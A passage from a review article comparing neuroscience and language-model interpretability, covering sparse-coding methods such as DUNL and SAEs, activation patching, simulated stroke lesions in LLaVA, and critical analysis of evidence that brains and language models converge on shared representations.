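$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x + \eta H^\top(y - a - Hx) - \eta\lambda\big),$$

where $y$ is the recording, $H$ applies the kernels, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the sparsity. Starting from $x = 0$, the first step gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta H^\top(y-a) - \eta\lambda)$, which is the formula for an SAE's encoder with particular weights and offsets. An ordinary SAE stops there and learns its encoder weights separately. DUNL repeats the step many times and uses the decoder's kernels throughout.

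Repeating the step matters when kernels overlap. Take two unit-norm kernels with a dot product of 0.6, and a recording that contains only the first, at strength 1. With $\eta = 1$ and no sparsity penalty, the first step gives strengths of 1 and 0.6, so the encoder wrongly detects the second event. By the fifth step the strengths are 1 and 0.08. An ordinary SAE could remove the false detection with a negative offset, but it would then also miss real events that are weak.

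In synthetic spike data with two kinds of event at random times, DUNL recovered both the kernels and the events. In recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, it separated, on single trials, two signals that are combined in the neurons' responses to a reward. One reflects salience, how much the reward stands out, and the other reflects reward prediction error, the difference between the reward and what the animal expected. DUNL also detected events in recordings from the thalamus and showed how neurons in the piriform cortex, a smell area, differed in their responses to overlapping odour pulses.

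Researchers can let DUNL infer when events happened or supply the times themselves. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* supplied the time of every odour pulse and learned one kernel for each neuron. Supplying the times solves the labelling problem because the events are already known, but it also prevents DUNL from discovering events that nobody had thought of.

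### What DUNL owes to language-model research

DUNL's main ideas come from sparse coding and algorithm unrolling, which turns the steps of an optimisation procedure into the layers of a network. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to some of the same roots, including 1990s signal-processing research on rebuilding a signal from a few entries in a large dictionary.

Demba Ba, one of DUNL's senior authors, says that SAEs became popular for language models only after the group's work (Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*). The group presented an early version of DUNL at a conference in 2022, a year before *Towards Monosemanticity*, although the *Neuron* paper came later. In their 2024 preprint, they contrasted DUNL with mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as explaining a black box after training. They argue that such an explanation may identify a feature that only correlates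 with what the network computes.

Language-model research has had more influence on how the group presents and evaluates its method. Costa, Matias and colleagues describe DUNL as a convolutional SAE and choose its settings using a procedure common in SAE research. The influence also runs the other way. The CRISP Group's *Interpretable Artificial and Natural Intelligence* lists DUNL alongside new SAE designs for AI models, including the one from *Projecting Assumptions*.

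### Dopamine signals in a freely moving mouse

In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) used DUNL on an experiment that had no trials to average. A mouse explored several items in a box while optical fibres recorded light from dopamine axons (the long extensions that carry neurons' signals) in the striatum. Each fibre collects light from many axons at once, so the recording has one signal per fibre rather than one per neuron.

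The team tested whether axons in the ventral (lower) striatum signal only value, while those in the dorsal (upper) striatum combine value with other things, such as movement and threat. They fitted models with different numbers of kernels and levels of sparsity, and compared their reconstruction errors. The most stable fit had one kernel in the ventral striatum and two in the dorsal striatum.

This fits the hypothesis, but a kernel describes only a signal's time course, not what the signal represents. One kernel could cover both value and movement if each produced a brief rise of the same shape, and a single value signal could need two kernels if it lasted longer after larger rewards. To establish what the dorsal kernels represent, researchers would have to show that one tracks value and the other tracks something else, such as the start of a movement.

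### An SAE inside a transformer trained on 256 mice

Freeman and colleagues inserted their SAE into POYO+, a transformer already trained to decode what a mouse sees and does from its neural activity. Other researchers compare SAE features from vision models with the visual cortex, but those models take images as input. The training data for POYO+ are calcium imaging recordings from hundreds of sessions with 256 mice. In calcium imaging, neurons glow more brightly when they are active.

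The SAE turns 64 numbers from near the end of POYO+ into 192 features. It is a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest feature activations. The best version kept 20 and explained 88.5 percent of the variance in the original 64 numbers. Twenty active features is a lot for a vector of that size, because sparse coding recovers features most reliably when very few are active together.

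The team studied responses in the primary visual cortex to striped patterns that moved in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies. They compared the original model with a version that passed its activations through the SAE.

| What POYO+ decodes | Without the SAE | With the SAE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (accuracy) | about 45% | above 40% | 12.5% |
| Temporal frequency (accuracy) | about 45% | above 40% | 20% |
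| Running speed (variance explained) | about 57% | about 52% | 0% |

Freeman and colleagues say that the SAE preserved performance. It kept at least 85 percent of the original above-chance accuracy for direction and 80 percent for frequency, so the loss is modest but not negligible.

The SAE units were more selective than the original dimensions. The median unit responded to 40 percent of the 40 combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 90 percent for the original dimensions, and one cluster of 14 units responded mainly to a single direction. Some of this selectivity comes from the SAE's design, which keeps only 20 of 192 features active at a time, so the average unit is inactive about 90 percent of the time. A unit that responds to 16 of the 40 combinations is far from having a single, simple meaning.

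A more basic question is whether these preferences reflect what the mouse saw or what POYO+ predicted. The team mapped each unit's preferences using the probabilities that POYO+ gave to each direction and frequency, not the pattern shown to the mouse. They kept only trials on which the model was fairly confident, but confident predictions can still be wrong. The SAE also sits directly before the layer that produces the answers. A unit that seems to respond to stripes moving at 270 degrees may therefore follow the model's answer of "270 degrees" instead.

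Freeman and colleagues also tested whether the SAE units carried information about the mice's genetic line, which POYO+ was not trained to predict. In each line, the fluorescent marker labels a particular population of neurons. The team concentrated on two lines that mark different inhibitory neurons, VIP and SST. A linear classifier could tell these lines apart almost as well from the SAE units as from the original activations, and individual SAE units were more likely than individual units in the original activations to be specific to one line.

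Each mouse belongs to only one line, so a unit that distinguishes the lines could be responding to any other difference between the two groups of recordings, such as brightness or the number of visible neurons. The team kept each session entirely in the training or the test data, but each mouse had three sessions, so the classifier may have been tested on mice that were also in the training data.

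A comparison with known biology gives somewhat better support. Earlier research found stronger direction tuning in VIP neurons than in SST neurons. Across eight separately trained SAEs, the units associated with VIP likewise had more and larger negative weights for direction. But all eight SAEs were trained on the same transformer, so their agreement doesn't show that the result holds in other mice.

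Finally, the team set selected units to zero. Removing those tuned to 0 degrees mainly reduced accuracy for that direction, and this held across twelve SAEs. Removing the units associated with SST lowered the accuracy of identifying SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 and left VIP accuracy unchanged. Freeman and colleagues attribute the partial effect to some units carrying information about both lines.

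Removing units that a classifier relies on will usually make that classifier worse, so the unchanged VIP accuracy is the more informative result. It shows that the SAE separated the two lines to some extent, but not that POYO+ uses cell type to decode what the mouse sees, because the researchers added the classifier and it isn't part of POYO+.

### Features of the brain or of the decoder

These ablations changed a computer model, not the mice's brains, and activation patching in speech decoders has the same limit. A feature can be essential to a decoder and have no counterpart in the brain. For instance, neurons in the visual cortex respond to direction in a graded way, but POYO+ is trained to sort directions into eight categories. If an SAE finds eight direction features, they may reflect the choice of stimuli. POYO+ also combines neural activity with a signal that specifies its task, so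 some features may represent that task.

Models trained to reproduce neural activity can have the same problem. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) explains that training can reward such a model for hidden activity that improves its reconstructions but has no counterpart in the brain. For example, a model might use an internal counter to predict when the next burst of firing will come. An SAE could find the counter, and deleting it would make the predictions worse, even if an outside signal triggers the bursts in the real neurons and they have no such counter.

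The paper's remedy is an injective readout, in which any two different hidden states must predict different neural activity. The model then can't keep a counter that has no effect on its predictions. This makes invented activity less likely, though the model could still keep a counter if its effect happened to fit the data. The remedy also doesn't apply directly to POYO+, which predicts stimuli and behaviour rather than neural activity.

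One workable test for POYO+ is to withhold half of the recorded neurons and compute features from the other half. If a feature predicts the withheld neurons better than the stimulus and the animal's behaviour do, it reflects activity that the neurons share. A feature that only duplicates the decoder's output should add little to what the stimulus and behaviour already predict.

DUNL and SAEs trained directly on recordings leave less room for this ambiguity, because their components have to add up to the recorded activity. But many different sets of components can add up to the same recording. Both methods favour sparse sets, and the brain may not organise its activity that way. Ba asks whether the extracted components are the true ones, and notes that a person usually still has to label them.

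## Interventions in models and interventions in brains

Finding a component with DUNL or an SAE cannot establish that the brain uses it. In a language model, researchers can test whether a component matters by changing it and watching the output. These experiments provide the strongest evidence in interpretability, but they are the hardest to carry over to a brain.

### Activation patching, step by step

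Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with activations from another run. Researchers can use it to study how a language model uses the subject of a sentence to choose the verb form.

1. They run the model on "The mice by the cat" and save its activations. This is the donor run.
2. They run it on "The mouse by the cat" and measure how strongly it prefers "move" to "moves". This is the recipient run.
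3. They repeat the recipient run, but overwrite one part of it, such as the output of one attention head at "cat", with the saved activations.
4. They let the remaining layers finish and measure the preference again.

If $m$ is the preference for "move", a common score is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{patched} - m_{recipient}}{m_{donor} - m_{recipient}}.$$

If the preference is 3 in the donor run, −2 in the recipient run and 1 after patching one head, the effect is 3/5. Patching that head produces 60 percent of the difference in preference between the two runs. Because the sentences differ only in their subject, the head must pass on information about the subject.

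Researchers can patch activations from a successful run into a failing one. If the failing run then succeeds, those activations are sufficient for success in that setting. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, and if the successful run then fails, the activations they replaced were necessary.

Very large patches are uninformative. If researchers overwrite the whole residual stream at one layer, for every token, the later layers receive the same input as in the donor run. The output therefore matches the donor run's, and the effect is 1 whatever the network has learned.

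### Why researchers cannot patch a brain

No method can save the complete state of a human brain. Researchers also cannot repeat a run from the same starting point, because a person who hears a sentence again has already heard it once, and responses vary between repetitions. Nor could they impose a saved pattern of activity on a whole population of human neurons.

Brain responses vary from trial to trial, so researchers have to compare averages. If an intervention shifts a response by half of its trial-to-trial standard deviation, they need about 64 trials with the intervention and 64 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift. In a model that computes the same output every time, one run with the intervention and one without it are enough to measure the effect on that input.

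Neurosurgeons intervene directly when they apply weak currents to the cortex before an operation to find places where the current stops a patient from speaking. But the current affects a great many neurons at once and produces activity unlike the brain's own, so it is closer to adding noise to a whole layer of a model than to patching.

### Patching a speech decoder

A network that takes brain signals as input is much easier to patch than the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) studies a decoder that turns recordings from electrodes inside the brain into speech. One participant said sentences aloud (vocalised speech), mouthed them silently (mimed speech) or imagined saying them. In the decoder, a convolutional layer with 64 channels detects short patterns in the signals, and a recurrent network combines them over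 time. The decoder then predicts a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each sound frequency at each moment.

The team ran the decoder on the same sentence in two modes and replaced all the activations of one convolutional or recurrent layer in one run with those from the other. The scores are correlations between predicted and target spectrograms.

| Recording given to the decoder | Source of the activations | Score |
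|---|---|---|
| Vocalised | Its own | 0.752 |
| Imagined | Its own | 0.725 |
| Mimed | Its own | 0.569 |
| Imagined | Vocalised | 0.954 |
| Mimed | Vocalised | 0.954 |
| Imagined | Mimed | 0.534 |
| Vocalised | Imagined | 0.177 |

Swapping in vocalised activations greatly improved decoding of the other two modes, while swapping in imagined activations severely impaired decoding of vocalised speech. Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that the gap between modes comes mainly from how the decoder organises information, not from the quality of the brain signals. A full swap can't separate these two explanations, because the decoder computes its vocalised activations from the vocalised recording, so the swap brings in both that recording's signal and the decoder's representation of it.

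The scores after a full swap are also puzzling. The decoder should then produce the donor's output, so a vocalised donor should score 0.752 and an imagined one 0.725. The scores are instead 0.954 and 0.177, and the paper doesn't explain why. When the team replaced a quarter of the convolutional channels in vocalised runs with imagined ones in another analysis, the scores were still 0.93 to 0.94. Activations from imagined speech, which is decoded less well, are unlikely to have raised the score from 0.752, so the unpatched score in that analysis was probably about 0.95. Perhaps the patching experiments used other sentences or another trained version of the decoder. If so, 0.954 and 0.177 may just be the decoder's ordinary scores for vocalised and imagined speech in those experiments.

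The team also inserted vocalised activations into imagined runs 16 convolutional channels at a time, and the four groups of channels scored 0.58, 0.54, 0.66 and 0.50. They then kept the best group and filled the other channels with activations from a different vocalised example. This scored 0.67, against 0.56 for random blocks of 16 channels. Some channels therefore seem to matter more than others for the transfer, although part of the difference is due to chance if the team chose and tested the group on the same sentences. When the team inserted imagined activations into vocalised runs, the chosen group did no better than random blocks.

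The team also blended the activations of two modes in different proportions. Decoding quality changed smoothly with the blend, which they interpret as a sign that the three modes lie on a continuum. But the later layers compute a continuous function, so their output changes gradually between any two sets of activations, related or not. An untrained decoder would be a useful control, since Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

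As with the ablations in POYO+, these patches changed a decoder, not a brain.

### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

Researchers can change activity in a healthy brain by choosing what a person reads. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) measured fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences. They built an encoding model to predict the size of each response from a GPT model's activations, then used it to find new sentences that should evoke unusually strong or weak responses. According to the EL Gazette (2025), a trade paper for English teachers, they chose two sets of 250 sentences from a collection of 1.8 million. As predicted, the two sets strongly raised and lowered activity in the language areas of new participants.

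Selection this extreme can produce a strong effect even when the model is inaccurate. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, those for the top 250 of 1.8 million sentences average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. If predictions and responses correlate at only 0.3, and that relationship holds at the extremes, those sentences should still evoke responses about 1.2 standard deviations above average.

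The experiment is still a harder test than an ordinary one on held-out data, because the predictions had to hold for unusual sentences in new people. It also shows that something about the sentences caused the difference in activity. Tuckute and colleagues found that a sentence's surprisal and well-formedness were key influences on the response. An encoding model with only those two predictors might therefore have chosen sentences that worked nearly as well. To show that the GPT model's other information matters, researchers could choose sentences that match on both properties but for which the model predicts different responses.

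In language-model terms, this experiment changed the prompt rather than directly editing the activations. A new sentence changes activity at every stage from the visual cortex to the language areas, so the result can't show which neurons produced the response or what would happen if only their activity changed.

### A simulated stroke

For more than 150 years, neurologists have used the impairments caused by strokes to work out what different brain regions do. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a language model in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. The University of South Carolina team posted it as a preprint in February 2026 and later published it in *Patterns*.

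According to the preprint, the team had a database of 410 people with chronic aphasia, a language impairment caused here by stroke. The database had complete data for 214 people who named pictures and 184 who completed sentences. The team sorted wrong answers into six types. For example, saying "goat" for "sheep" is an error of meaning, and saying "sheeb" is an error of sound. For each of 24 brain regions, the team then fitted a regression that used a person's mix of errors to predict how much of the region the stroke had destroyed. In held-out patients, the regressions explained at most 26 percent of the variance.

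Next, they gave the same tests to LLaVA, a model with 13 billion parameters that accepts images and text. They damaged one of its 40 layers at a time by changing a random share of the weights:

$$w' = w(1 + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

A larger $\sigma$ means more severe damage. The team used the regressions to predict a brain lesion from each damaged model's mix of errors. They then found the five patients with the most similar errors and correlated the predicted lesion with those patients' average real lesion. They used random groups of five patients as the baseline.

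| Test | Damaged models | Matched patients beat the baseline | Mean gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming | 1,987 | 67.1% | 0.013 |
| Sentence completion | 2,228 | 68.3% | 0.071 |

By chance, matched patients would beat the baseline about half the time. In picture naming, the median gain was 0.073, far above the mean, so the losses when matching failed were usually larger than the gains when it succeeded. The damaged models are also not independent, because slightly different amounts of noise in one layer can produce nearly the same errors.

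A larger problem is that the errors did not need to come from a language model. Suppose we randomly generate errors for an imaginary patient, and most are errors of meaning. The regressions would predict the damage typical of real patients with such errors. The five closest real patients would also make mostly errors of meaning, and the team used their data to fit the regressions, so their lesions would tend to match the prediction better than those of randomly chosen patients. Until someone runs invented errors through the same procedure, we can't tell how much of the 67 percent depends on the language model.

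Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with another result. Errors of meaning predicted damage to the brain's ventral (lower) language pathway, and errors of sound predicted damage to the dorsal (upper) one. They note that this division may come from the patient data used to fit the regressions.

The study therefore does not show that damage to a particular layer corresponds to damage to a particular brain region, a question the preprint leaves to future work. In the model, errors of meaning peaked with damage to roughly layers 8 to 20, while damage to the first five layers had less effect. Errors of sound were much rarer than in patients, plausibly because the model works with tokens instead of speech sounds.

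Fridriksson, who has an ownership interest in companies with patents on the method, told Europa Press in *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA* (2026) that the method establishes cause and effect, whereas earlier comparisons were correlational. This is true within the model and within the brain, since damage caused the errors in each. The link between the two is still a correlation, and Fridriksson also said that they match in their patterns of failure, not in their structures.

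In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found less resemblance between the models and patients. They set parameters to zero and scored the models' language with the Text Aphasia Battery, a test for clinical symptoms. The patterns of symptoms differed qualitatively from human aphasia.

### When removing a part misleads

Disabling one part of a system can disturb other parts that would work well without it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) demonstrated this in rats and songbirds. Briefly silencing the motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned movement, and briefly silencing a brain area called Nif in songbirds disrupted their song. Yet both skills recovered on their own after the same areas were permanently destroyed. In the birds, silencing Nif had disturbed HVC, a song area that receives signals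 from it. After permanent damage to Nif, HVC's activity recovered within days, along with the song.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c + s - 5)$, where $s$ is a useful signal and $c$ comes from a component whose output is always 5. A signal of 3 gives an output of 3. If a researcher sets $c$ to zero, the output becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 0$, and the signal is lost. The component then appears to carry the signal, although its constant output carries no information. Replacing $c$ with its average, as Guo and colleagues did with the semantic features in their encoding model, avoids this mistake. Patching usually avoids it too, because the new values come from a real run.

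Some of the simulated strokes probably had effects of this kind. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest that the most severely damaged models often gave no answer because text generation had collapsed, not because they had lost a particular language skill. The team excluded models that gave no answer more than 95 percent of the time, but milder disruption could have affected the rest.

Compensation has the opposite effect and makes an important part look useless. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the correct name to the end of a sentence. When they disabled these heads, backup heads took over much of the copying within the same run. If either of two heads can supply the name, removing only one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. But if both are off, restoring either one brings the name back. Each head is sufficient but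 not necessary, which is why researchers patch in both directions. A computer can test all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2, but nobody can test every pair of brain regions in a patient.

More than two parts may contribute to the same function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. The choice of test can also hide damage. Fridriksson and colleagues cite studies in which models kept their scores on a multiple-choice benchmark after losing 40 percent of their layers, but predicted ordinary text less well as researchers removed more layers.

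After damage, brains have much longer to compensate than models do. A damaged model can use only what it already has, unless someone retrains it. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) restored much of a damaged model's language ability by retraining its intact "experts", subnetworks that each process only some of the input. Patients with chronic aphasia have also had time to recover and relearn, so their errors reflect both the stroke and the recovery. The South Carolina study tested its models without retraining them. It might be better to compare those models with patients in the first days after a stroke, or to retrain them for a while before comparing them with chronic patients.

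## What the results show about convergence between brains and language models

A brain and a language model can represent sentences similarly for different reasons, just as a stroke patient and a damaged model can make the same errors for different reasons. Researchers often call this similarity convergence, meaning that the two systems formed separately but arrived at similar representations. The strength of the claim depends on whether the systems are supposed to share information, a representational geometry, individual features or a mechanism.

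### Four things brains and models could share

The least demanding claim is that brain activity and the model's activations carry some of the same information about a sentence. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) points out that an encoding model that predicts held-out brain responses is enough to show this.

Shared geometry means that sentences close together in the model are also close together in the brain. Good predictions don't guarantee this, because a regression can rely on a small part of what the model represents. Suppose four sentences differ in topic and in whether they mention an animal. In the model, changing the topic moves a sentence's vector by 20 units, and adding an animal moves it by 2. Suppose also that a brain region responds only to whether the sentence mentions an animal.

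| The two sentences differ in | Pairs | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Topic only | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 20.1 | 2 |

An encoding model can predict this region perfectly by giving the topic a weight of zero, yet the two sets of distances have a correlation of −0.5 across the six pairs.

Shared features would mean that both systems divide the input into the same meaningful parts. A matching geometry can't show this, because rotating a space changes its axes but none of its distances. To show that features are shared, researchers would have to extract them from the brain and the model separately, pair them up using some sentences, and show that the two features in each pair still respond alike to new sentences.

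A shared mechanism would mean that both systems also compute their features by the same steps. To show this, researchers would need interventions that have corresponding effects in both systems, and evidence that rival mechanisms carrying the same information fit the brain less well. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that this is currently hard to judge for language, because neuroscientists understand the brain's language mechanisms much less well than its visual ones.

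The claims mostly get stronger, but a later claim doesn't always imply the one before it. For example, two systems could share every feature and still have different geometries, because one heavily weights a feature that barely affects the other.

### What the earlier findings support

Most of the evidence in the earlier sections is about the information that brains and language models share. SAE features predict fMRI responses in the language areas, and BERT's parse depths match brain activity as a listener's interpretation of a sentence changes. Both results are possible even if the brain doesn't use the model's features or compute them the way the model does.

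Some evidence suggests that brains and language models share a geometry. Distances between noun representations in the hippocampus partly match those in GPT-2. How well brains and models match also depends on the stimuli. When Fodor and colleagues compared sentences that shared most of their words but differed in who did what to whom, the similarities between sentence representations in the transformers no longer matched those in the brain's language network.

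One study came closest to showing that brains and language models share features. It found that a model's general features predict activity in the language areas better than its specific ones, but all the features it tested came from the model. None of the studies so far has extracted features separately from recordings of the human language areas and from a language model, and then paired them.

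The evidence that brains and language models share a mechanism is even weaker. The correlation of 0.23 between hippocampal weights and GPT-2's weights could arise because both are sensitive to relevant words. Also, a running summary explains brain responses to long stories better than a transformer's long context window does.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument for convergence comes from AI research. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks with different designs, trained on different objectives and kinds of data, represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are likewise partial records of the same reality, so a network that models either well enough should learn a statistical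 model of the events behind both. Huh and colleagues expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive this convergence.

They discuss brains only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, explains that if the hypothesis is right and better models approach a common representation that brains also have, larger and more capable models should match brains more closely.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. In 2023 Antonello and colleagues found that larger language models predict fMRI responses better, but larger models usually also have longer vectors, which give the regression more features to predict from. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) reports that models' match with the brain's language network peaks fairly early in training, while their abilities keep improving. This is compatible with models converging on what the language network does, but not with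 models steadily approaching a single representation that the network shares.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) examines a stronger version of the hypothesis. Researchers have translated between the embedding spaces of different networks using only each space's internal geometry, with no examples of which items correspond. This can work if each item's distances to all the others are distinctive enough to identify it. The study applies this idea to brain recordings and recovers a shared space directly from the neural data, without relying on a regression from a model to the brain. But human brains have a common anatomy and develop in similar ways, so a space shared between people is not evidence that language models have it too.

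*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the reported similarity may be spurious, because larger networks allow more chance correlations. It also suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on the statistical structure that generates their data rather than on reality itself. For a language model, that structure includes the people who wrote the text.

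### One geometry for two languages

The best evidence that a geometry can be shared while single neurons respond differently comes from within individual brains. In *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, published in *Cell* in 2026, Yan, Hayden, Sheth and colleagues recorded hippocampal neurons in four people with epilepsy who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. The volunteers listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts in each language, read short phrases aloud and held unscripted conversations.

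*The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) reports that usually only a handful of neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". Most neurons had substantially different preferences in the two languages. But the distances between words were preserved, so if two English words evoked similar patterns across the whole population, their Spanish translations did too.

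A rotation can produce this combination. For example, suppose we measure two neurons' responses relative to their baseline, and the Spanish responses are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees.

| Word | English: neurons 1 and 2 | Spanish: neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat / gato | 4, 1 | −1, 4 |
| dog / perro | 3, 2 | −2, 3 |
| door / puerta | −3, 1 | −1, −3 |

Neuron 1 clearly separates the animals from the door in English, but in Spanish neuron 2 does this instead. In both languages, though, the distance from "cat" to "dog" is 1.4 and the distance from "cat" to "door" is 7. Yan and colleagues found that nearly the same neurons contributed to both languages, along different directions. They suggest this keeps the languages from interfering with each other.

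Multilingual BERT (mBERT), a language model trained on many languages, showed the same arrangement as the brain. The two could have differed, because a system can also keep two languages apart by adding a constant to every Spanish response, which preserves the distances without rotating anything. However, mBERT relied more than the brain did on how words are spelled.

Noise makes any two estimates of a neuron's preferences differ, so a difference between languages is meaningful only if it exceeds the difference between two halves of the recordings in one language. The matched stories could also produce some of the shared geometry. Words that occur close together in the English version usually do so in the Spanish version, and slow changes in neural activity would make the responses to them similar in both. Comparing only words that are far apart in both versions would remove this effect.

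It is uncertain whether the finding generalizes, because it comes from four patients and two related languages. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) adds a little support from an fMRI study of people who read stories in English and Chinese. Their representations of meaning were largely shared between the two languages, but each language altered them in systematic ways. In Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?*, Hayden says that brains and language models may be converging on similar solutions, but that this doesn't mean AI works exactly like the brain.

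The study has mixed implications for the four claims. It supports the view that the hippocampus and mBERT share a geometry. But if one person's hippocampus can have the same geometry with two different sets of neural preferences, a matching geometry is very weak evidence that the brain and a model share anything more specific.

### Separate neurons for separate kinds of thinking

Brains and language models could also divide up their work in similar ways. In the human brain, language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects each depend mainly on a different network of regions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have a similar division by giving 46 tasks from these four domains to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

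Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". To find the neurons that mattered, the team used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. For each MLP neuron $i$, it computes

$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\,original} - z_i^{\,alternative}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the model's preference for the original answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 for one problem and 1 for the other, and the preference rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, its attribution is 0.4. The method estimates the effect of patching every neuron from a few runs, instead of patching the neurons one at a time.

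For each task, the team selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9 percent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent between tasks in different domains. The team then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problem and measured how much accuracy fell on every other task.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Tasks | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
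|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average fall was 25.9 percent within domains and 2.5 percent across them. Formal reasoning raises the within-domain average because it supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs, and nine of its 20 tasks are arithmetic. If each domain counts equally, the fall within domains is about 19 percent, still roughly eight times the fall across them.

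This is strong causal evidence that the models use partly separate neurons for these domains. But the separation is far from complete. Even tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance, since two random lists of 0.1 percent of the neurons would overlap by only about 0.05 percent.

The evidence that this division resembles the brain's is more indirect, because the study includes no brain recordings. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains using earlier research on the four brain networks, and they note that many of the tasks have not been tested directly against brain responses. The grouping of computer code with arithmetic is some evidence of a resemblance, since code looks like language but mainly engages the brain's formal reasoning network. But several of the code tasks asked for the output of short Python programs, some of which involved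 arithmetic, so they would be expected to share neurons with arithmetic tasks even if the division did not resemble the brain's.

An alternative explanation is that the models separate topics. Han and colleagues argue against this using GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the three kinds of reasoning, but didn't separate those three from one another. But patching scores for a task that a model can't do may be mostly noise, which would hide a division by topic. The team's direct controls for similarity between prompts are better evidence. It would also help to test domains that the brain is not known to separate, such as questions about cooking and questions about sport. If those also relied on separate neurons, the division would look less specifically human.

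Earlier results were less consistent. *The LLM Language Network* (2024) borrowed a method from neuroscience to find units in 18 models that respond more to language than to other input. Disabling those units severely impaired the models' language, and the units matched recordings from the brain's language network better than random units did. But the same approach gave substantially different results between models when used to find reasoning and social units. Han and colleagues used larger models and chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which may explain why they found a clearer division.

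### How much simple features explain

The most influential evidence for convergence comes from brain scores, which measure how well models predict brain responses. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and in one set it accounted for all the explainable variance. Models that predicted the next word better also scored higher, which the team took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained transformers scored surprisingly well.

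Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings. For two fMRI experiments in which people read short passages, they started with a sentence's length and its position in the passage, and then added more complex features. At each stage they calculated the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that the simpler features could account for:

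$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{both} - R^2_{simple}}{R^2_{GPT\text{-}2}}.$$

Suppose GPT-2 XL alone explains 10 units of variance, the simple features alone explain 9, and both together explain 11. GPT-2 XL then adds only 2 units to what the simple features explain. The other 8 of its 10 units are shared with them, so $\Omega$ is 80 percent.

| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
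|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus word meanings without context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense of each word in its sentence | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Length and position explain a lot, but word meaning also makes a large contribution, so the model and the brain do share information of some interest. Context, which transformers are especially good at using, contributes little.

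The other two sets of recordings were less favourable to GPT-2 XL. In ECoG recordings of people reading sentences, a word's position alone accounted for 82 percent of what the model explained. In fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, the model did no better than chance.

In the passage experiments, sentence length and position accounted for at least 98 percent of the variance in brain responses that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. The model's activation function (a smooth relative of the ReLU) turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so when researchers add up the vectors of all the words in a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length. The model also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, and even random position vectors give sentences in the same position similar representations. An untrained transformer's brain score is therefore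 not evidence that its architecture is brain-like.

In their 2026 follow-up, Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to 45 models. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, a model's skill at next-word prediction no longer correlated significantly with its brain score, unless they included static word vectors in the comparison. Transformers also did not consistently score higher than recurrent networks. If brain scores can't distinguish the two architectures, they can't show that the brain shares a mechanism such as attention with transformers.

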